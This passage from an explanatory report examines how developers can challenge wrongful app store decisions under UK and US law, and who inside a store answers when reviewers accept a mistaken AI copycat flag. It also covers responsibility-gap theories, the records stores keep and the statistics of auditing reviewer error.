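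If the appeal fails, the developer can apply for mediation through CEDR. Google then reviews the complaint and can reverse its decision, agree to mediate, or refuse. It may refuse if the dispute falls outside the scheme, or if its own evidence shows that the developer is "clearly not in compliance". The second ground is a weakness because the dispute is often about whether the developer broke the rules. If Google's evidence is mainly a mistaken flag, the mistake could keep the developer from reaching a mediator. Mediation doesn't bind either side or stop the developer from going to court.

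Apple's equivalent commitments also cover reasons for rejections, appeals to the App Review Board and complaints about removals.

Google also agreed to publish figures about app review. Its first UK report, due by 30 September 2026, covers April to June and needs to include only the figures that Google reports twice a year, such as the number of submissions and the rates of rejection and suspension. The most useful figures, which are the number of complaints and appeals and the share in which Google changed its decision, aren't required until the annual report, due by 31 March 2027. Neither report has to include how often reviewers disagree with the software.

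Google will also attest that its review is fair, objective and non-discriminatory, but a company's attestation about itself is much weaker evidence than an outside audit.

Individual developers in the UK also have data protection rights similar to those in the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". This looks more promising for a developer than a test of whether a person took part at all, because a reviewer who spends ten seconds confirming a fraud score might not count as meaningfully involved. Courts will have to decide how much involvement is enough.

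The commitments to the CMA don't give a defrauded user any way to get compensation. They concern how the stores treat developers.

### Section 230 and the developer contract in the United States

In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act makes it hard to sue a store over an app it approved. The law, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Deciding what to publish is a typical part of a publisher's job, so the law also protects a store's decision to approve an app.

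The plaintiffs in *Diep v. Apple* downloaded Toast Plus, a fake app that they believed was a version of the cryptocurrency wallet Toast Wallet, and thieves took their cryptocurrency. They sued Apple for, among other things, failing to keep the app out of the App Store. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld the dismissal of the case. It held that Section 230 barred the claims that depended on Apple's decision to review and publish the app.

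The plaintiffs also accused Apple of misleading customers about how safe the App Store was. The court held that Section 230 didn't bar these claims, because Apple had made the statements itself, but they failed because the plaintiffs hadn't described the alleged deception in enough detail. A future victim who can identify a particular promise and show that they relied on it might get further. The decision was unpublished, so it isn't binding precedent, although other courts can follow it.

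Section 230 generally protects a service even if it knew about the harmful content. For victims, this is the biggest difference from EU law. If the real developer of Sparrow Wallet had repeatedly warned Apple, or a reviewer had ignored a correct AI flag, that could help defeat Apple's protection in the EU but wouldn't by itself defeat it in the US. A judge may also dismiss a case before Apple has to hand over its review records, so the victims may never learn whether such a flag existed.

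Plaintiffs in the casino-style app cases accuse Apple, Google and Meta of profiting from illegal gambling through apps that sell virtual chips, which can't be exchanged for cash. They object mainly to the companies processing the payments and taking a commission of around 30%, not to their publishing the apps. In September 2025, Edward Davila, a federal judge in California, ruled that Section 230 didn't protect the companies from this theory, because processing a payment isn't publishing. He let many of the claims continue but allowed an immediate appeal to the Ninth Circuit, so his ruling didn't settle the question.

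The payment theory could help someone who paid a scam app through the store's own payment system, for example for a worthless virus scanner. It would help victims of a fake cryptocurrency wallet less, because thieves usually take the cryptocurrency directly and the store processes no payment. Neither theory depends on how well the reviewer did their job, so American courts may decide many of these cases without considering whether a store's human review was adequate.

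A wrongly refused developer has a different problem, the Apple Developer Program License Agreement, which developers must accept to distribute apps through the App Store. It allows Apple to reject an app "for any reason", even if the app meets all of Apple's requirements. It also lets Apple stop offering an app with or without cause, limits Apple's liability to $50 in most cases and generally sends disputes to courts in California. Even if the budgeting studio proved that its app broke no rule, it might not be able to show that Apple breached the contract.

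The makers of Coronavirus Reporter, an app for sharing information about COVID-19 symptoms, sued after Apple rejected it in 2020. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of their case in 2023. Their contract claim failed because they couldn't identify a specific term that Apple had broken. Their antitrust claims failed partly because they hadn't plausibly defined a market in which Apple had harmed competition. Antitrust law protects competition, so one developer's losses from a mistaken refusal aren't enough to support a claim.

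The contract also matters outside the US. An earlier version of Apple's *Redress Rights in Connection with the European Union Digital Services Act* tells developers that they can go to court "in accordance with" the licence agreement. EU and national laws can override some of the agreement's terms, and the DSA preserves a developer's right to sue. But where no such law applies, the contract may allow Apple to refuse an app even if its own guidelines don't justify the refusal.

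## Who should answer inside the company, and what records that takes

Whatever the law requires of the store, someone inside the company has to explain a wrongful decision, correct it and prevent the next one. The reviewer who confirmed the decision is the easiest person to find, but may have had little influence over how the mistake happened.

### An invented case

In this invented case, the budgeting app has been in the store for a year and earns the studio $400 a day. The studio built it from a template licensed from another company, as did the makers of several similar apps. When the studio submits an update, a model compares the app with the rest of the catalogue and marks it as a copy of an older one.

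The reviewer sees the two apps side by side with the words "94% match". She has about six minutes. The studio has attached a note about its licence, but the note is on another screen and she doesn't open it. She agrees that the app is a copy, and the store removes it. The studio appeals, and the store restores the app 15 days later, after the studio has lost $6,000.

Suppose an internal investigation then finds the following.

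| Person or team | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The apps looked alike. She didn't know that the model was often wrong about templates | Whether to open the note, agree, or pass the case to a senior colleague |
| Manager who set the pace | Reviewers who opened developers' notes fell behind the target of 80 apps a day | The target, and whether difficult cases counted for more |
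| Team that built the model | In testing, 20% of matches between apps built from templates were wrong | The threshold for a match, and whether the screen showed a warning |
| Executives who chose the process | Total reviews, rejections and average review times, but no error rates | Staffing, the figures they received, and whether one reviewer could remove a live app |

The reviewer made a mistake, since she could have opened the note. But the model team knew most about why the match might be wrong, and could have prevented the mistake most easily by putting a warning on the screen. The manager knew the target discouraged the check that would have saved the app. The executives knew least about errors, but that is a poor excuse because they chose which figures to receive.

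Small changes to the facts would change who has the most to explain. If the model team had told the manager about the 20% and the manager hadn't passed it on, the manager would have more to explain. If the screen had shown a warning and the reviewer had ignored it, the reviewer would have more to explain. If the store had bought the model from another company, the team that bought it would have to explain why it hadn't tested the model on templates first.

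The executives' position in this case resembles one that Apple describes. Its Executive Review Board, a group of senior leaders, makes the final decision on which apps the store carries. Apple says the board receives updates on processing times, approvals and rejections, and new kinds of app. Apple doesn't mention reviewers' error rates, though the board may get these another way. Executives who see only speed and volume will notice a growing queue long before they notice a rise in wrongful removals.

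### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, gave the best-known account of how blame reaches the wrong person. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that people who work with automated systems can become a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for failures they had little control over and so protecting the technology's reputation.

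One of Elish's examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. They made serious errors, which became the focus of much of the public discussion. Elish also drew attention to the automation, which had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them when flying was especially difficult.

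A reviewer who mostly confirms correct flags is in a similar position when a wrong one arrives. However, developers rarely learn a reviewer's name, so the public usually criticizes the store for a wrongful removal. If app review has a moral crumple zone, it is probably inside the company, where the reviewer might get a poor performance rating or lose a contract.

Apple's Business Excellence team audits reviews and looks for the root causes of problems so that it can make improvements, "whether to tools or performance management of reviewers". In the invented case, the store could fix the screen or coach the reviewer to open developers' notes, but coaching her would not help the next reviewer who sees "94% match" and has six minutes.

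Under Elish's concept, the person closest to a failure can still be at fault. The concept applies only when blame exceeds control, so an investigator first has to find out how much control the person had.

### Whether anyone is responsible at all

Some philosophers worry that nobody can fairly be blamed for certain failures. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias assumed that people are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough. A machine that learns may behave in ways neither its makers nor its users could have foreseen. Matthias argued that this leaves a gap, because the machine can't take responsibility and holding the people responsible would be unjust.

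This argument is fairly weak for a model that compares apps. The model team could measure how often the model's matches were wrong, even though it couldn't have predicted that the model would mark this particular app as a copy. If the model marks 5,000 apps a year and 3% of the matches are wrong, the store can expect to suspect about 150 honest developers a year, without knowing which ones. Whoever decides to use the model can therefore answer for whether the process protects those developers.

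Blame is harder to assign when many people contribute to a mistake and each has a reasonable defence. Suppose the model was right about 97% of its matches, the manager's target was normal for the company, and the reviewer followed her training. The studio's loss was still avoidable, but perhaps no individual deserves much blame for it.

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish having no one to blame from other gaps, such as having no one who can explain what happened or who accepts a duty to prevent it. Daniel Tigard (2021) goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, arguing that the ways people already hold each other responsible are flexible enough to cope with such technology. On either view, a store can make sure someone is able to explain the removal to the studio and has the job of preventing another.

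The simplest approach is to name the people who will answer for mistakes before anything goes wrong. One manager might answer for reviewers' targets and one engineer for each version of the model. They would need the power to change what they answer for, including pausing the model or paying for more reviewing time. Without that power, the store would only be shifting blame from reviewers to a more senior person who couldn't fix the problem either.

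### When the reviewer shares responsibility

A reviewer shares responsibility for accepting a wrong suggestion if she has the training to recognise the mistake, enough time, the relevant evidence and real authority to disagree. Suppose the reviewer in the invented case had 20 minutes, the licence appeared next to the match, and her manager encouraged people to question the model. If she still confirmed the match without reading the licence, she neglected her main job. Excusing her would make it hard to explain why the store has human reviewers.

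Apple documents its reviewers' training and authority better than the time and evidence they are given. Apple says new employees receive four to six weeks of training before they review any apps, and reviewers can pass difficult cases to specialists. EY's 2025 audit for Apple found that all new team members had successfully completed the training.

Apple doesn't publish how long reviewers get for an app that software has marked as a copy. It says "manual and automated tagging" helps reviewers decide whether to approve or reject a submission, but it doesn't describe the tags or the evidence that comes with them. Productivity targets may weaken reviewers' authority to disagree with the software by discouraging them from asking a specialist for help.

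One person's responsibility doesn't reduce anyone else's. Blame doesn't have to be divided among people the way a fixed sum of compensation would be. A careless reviewer and a manager who set an impossible target can both be fully answerable for what they did.

### Contract staff

Contractors made up about 11% of the App Store's moderators in mid-2026 (77 of 687), according to PPC Land. Apple doesn't publish how many of the contractors review apps.

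Contracting can make it harder to establish who set the conditions for a mistake. An outside firm may manage the reviewer, while the firm's contract with the store sets the price or the deadline. After a wrongful removal, the store has a reason to blame the firm, and the firm has a reason to call the mistake one person's lapse. The reviewer may have no contact with the engineers who built the model, and may worry about losing the job if they often disagree with the model. It is not known whether any of this happens at Apple.

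A store that outsources review but chooses the screen, the rules and the contract terms should still answer for them. It can require the outside firm to keep the same records as its own teams and give contractors the same training and right to escalate cases. Apple describes its four to six weeks of training as for new employees, so it is unclear whether contractors also receive it.

### Records that show more than who clicked

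The review log that EY checked at Apple shows who did what and when. Apple may keep other records that the audit doesn't describe. But an investigator who had only this log in the invented case would learn nothing about the model, the target or the missing warning. The investigator could then blame the reviewer because the log, though accurate, omits everyone else.

To trace responsibility further, a store would need records like these:

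| Record | What it could establish in the invented case |
|---|---|
| Everything the model showed, and when | Whether the reviewer saw "94% match" before she looked at the app |
| Model version and threshold | Who approved that version, and whether they had tested it on templates |
| The reviewer's first judgement | Whether she would have approved the app without the match |
| Time spent and screens opened | Whether she opened the note about the licence |
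| Reason for agreeing or overriding | Whether she compared the apps herself or relied on the percentage |
| Targets and known error rates on that day | What the manager, the model team and the executives could have acted on |

The store would have to save the model's output at the time, because a later version might give the same two apps a different score. Asking for a first judgement takes extra time, so a store might do it for a random 5% of cases.

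Reviewers should give a reason when they agree with the model as well as when they disagree. If they have to explain only overrides, agreeing becomes the quicker option. The reason can be short. A box labelled "no licence found" would have prompted the reviewer to look for one. But people can invent reasons after they have decided, so a plausible reason isn't proof of a careful review.

The explanation a developer receives can't replace this record. In its audit report on Google Play (Google, 2025), EY describes a system that automatically generates and sends a statement of reasons when Google restricts content. Such a statement can cite the right rule without showing how the reviewer reached the decision.

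Some records about models probably exist already. EY found that Google's policies require different people to approve and implement changes to its moderation systems. If Google records their names, an investigator could find who approved the version that produced a wrong flag and ask what they knew about its errors.

Detailed logs also let managers monitor their staff more closely. If a manager uses the time records to discipline slow reviewers, they will have another reason to accept the AI's suggestions quickly. A store could reduce this risk by opening individual records only to investigate a complaint or a suspected error, and otherwise using figures for whole teams.

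### Why an override rate proves little

The easiest figure to calculate from these records is the override rate, the share of suggestions that reviewers reject. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 suggestions, of which 20 are wrong. One rejects only those 20, while the other accepts them and rejects 20 correct ones. Both have an override rate of 2%, but the first made no mistakes and the second made 40.

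The override rate is even less useful as a target. If a manager required reviewers to override 5% of suggestions as proof of independent judgement, each would have to reject 50, and at least 30 of those would be correct. The rate also falls when the model improves, even if the reviewers are as careful as before.

### How many cases an audit needs

A better measure is how often reviewers accept suggestions that are wrong. To estimate it, a store needs enough wrong suggestions. The usual formula for the number is

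*n* = 1.96² × *q* × (1 − *q*) / *e*²,

where *q* is the share of wrong suggestions that reviewers accept, *e* is the margin of error, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The store doesn't know *q* in advance, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest *n*. For a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 384.16, so the audit needs about 385 wrong suggestions. It needs more if they come from only a few reviewers, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other.

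Wrong suggestions are hard to collect if the model is usually right. If 2% of suggestions are wrong, the store has to check about 19,250 random cases to find 385 wrong ones. The check should be blind, meaning that a second reviewer judges each app without seeing the suggestion or the first decision. At 20 minutes per app, this would take about 6,400 hours, or three and a half people working for a year. That is a lot of work for one estimate, but 19,250 cases are only about 0.2% of the submissions Apple reviewed in 2025.

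The second reviewers will also make mistakes, and even a low error rate can distort the audit. Suppose they judge 98% of cases correctly. They would identify 377 of the 385 wrong suggestions, but they would also disagree with about 377 correct ones, so about half of the model's apparent errors would be correct suggestions. If the first reviewers had accepted 40% of the wrong suggestions and nearly all of the correct ones, the audit would show them accepting about 70% of the wrong suggestions. The store could avoid this by sending all 750 or so disagreements to a senior reviewer who doesn't know which answer came from the model.

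The store can make the audit smaller by accepting a margin of error of 10 percentage points instead of 5, which requires only 97 wrong suggestions, or 4,850 random cases. It can also reduce the number of cases by sampling more heavily where it expects errors, such as among apps built from templates, as long as it adjusts for this when it calculates the overall rate.

Some categories are small enough to check completely. Apple took 186 measures under its rule against copycat apps in the EU in the first half of 2025. Reviewing them all again at 20 minutes each would take 62 hours. That could reveal wrongful removals like the one in the invented case, but not copies that Apple had left in the store.

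Planting test cases takes much less work than random checking. The store can prepare 385 apps for which it knows the right answer, attach a wrong suggestion to each, and mix them into reviewers' normal work. It doesn't need the other 18,865 cases. For comparison, other reviewers could judge some of the same apps without AI assistance.

The main weakness of planted test cases is that reviewers may recognise them, perhaps because the developer has no history or a colleague has already seen the same app. If reviewers recognise a fifth of the tests and get all of those right, a true acceptance rate of 40% will look like 32%. Disguised versions of real apps from old appeals would be harder to recognise. Planted cases include only the kinds of mistake that someone thought to plant, so a store would still need some random checks to find the others.

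### What the stores and their auditors disclose

Both stores carry out some quality checks, but neither publishes how often app reviewers accept wrong suggestions. Apple says it audits reviewers' work, also monitors the work of new reviewers, and uses what it learns to update its guidance. It doesn't publish how many reviews it checks, how many it finds wrong, or whether the checker can see the original decision.

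The EY audits provide some outside evidence, mostly about procedures. For Apple, EY took a sample of app reviews and checked that each had a recorded result and that Apple had told the developer. EY doesn't mention a second person judging the apps blind. EY also examined a sample of apps and notes that Apple documented the findings and shared them with the relevant teams, so this sample may have come from an internal quality check. Apple removed the details from the public version.

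EY treated an error rate above 5% as serious enough to affect its conclusion. This threshold applies to the requirements EY tested, such as acting in a "diligent, objective and proportionate" way. Apple defined that phrase largely by reference to its general business conduct policy. A pass therefore doesn't mean that at least 95% of Apple's decisions about apps were correct.

EY's audit for Google covers models in more detail. EY examined one sample moderation system and found that Google had monitored its performance all year and that it had not changed significantly, as measured against thresholds set in advance. This is useful evidence of stability but not of accuracy, since a model that was wrong about 20% of template apps all year would also be stable. The public version doesn't identify the system, which may not have been one that checks apps. As in the Apple audit, EY gave no opinion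 on the design or operation of the algorithms.

Even a small test can expose a problem, but it can't measure precisely how common the problem is. EY checked 30 notices that people had sent Google about allegedly illegal content, and found that in two cases Google hadn't told the person how to challenge its decision. EY gave Google a negative conclusion on that requirement. Two failures in 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 1% to 22%. An estimate of how often reviewers rely on wrong suggestions would be just as imprecise if it came from 30 cases.

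The Google audit also includes a failure that was more the responsibility of whoever decided how many people worked on appeals than of any individual reviewer. In June 2024, Google took too long to tell developers the results of their appeals about apps. According to EY, Google then assigned more people to appeals, reorganised the work and improved the training materials. EY found that the decisions it sampled from the following 11 months went out on time.

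These audits only cover the period up to May 2025, and more recent evidence is scarce. On 11 August 2026, Apple's *European Digital Services Act (DSA)* page still listed the August 2025 audit as the latest. Weekly submissions have more than doubled since that audit, and Apple hasn't said whether its quality checks have grown at the same rate.
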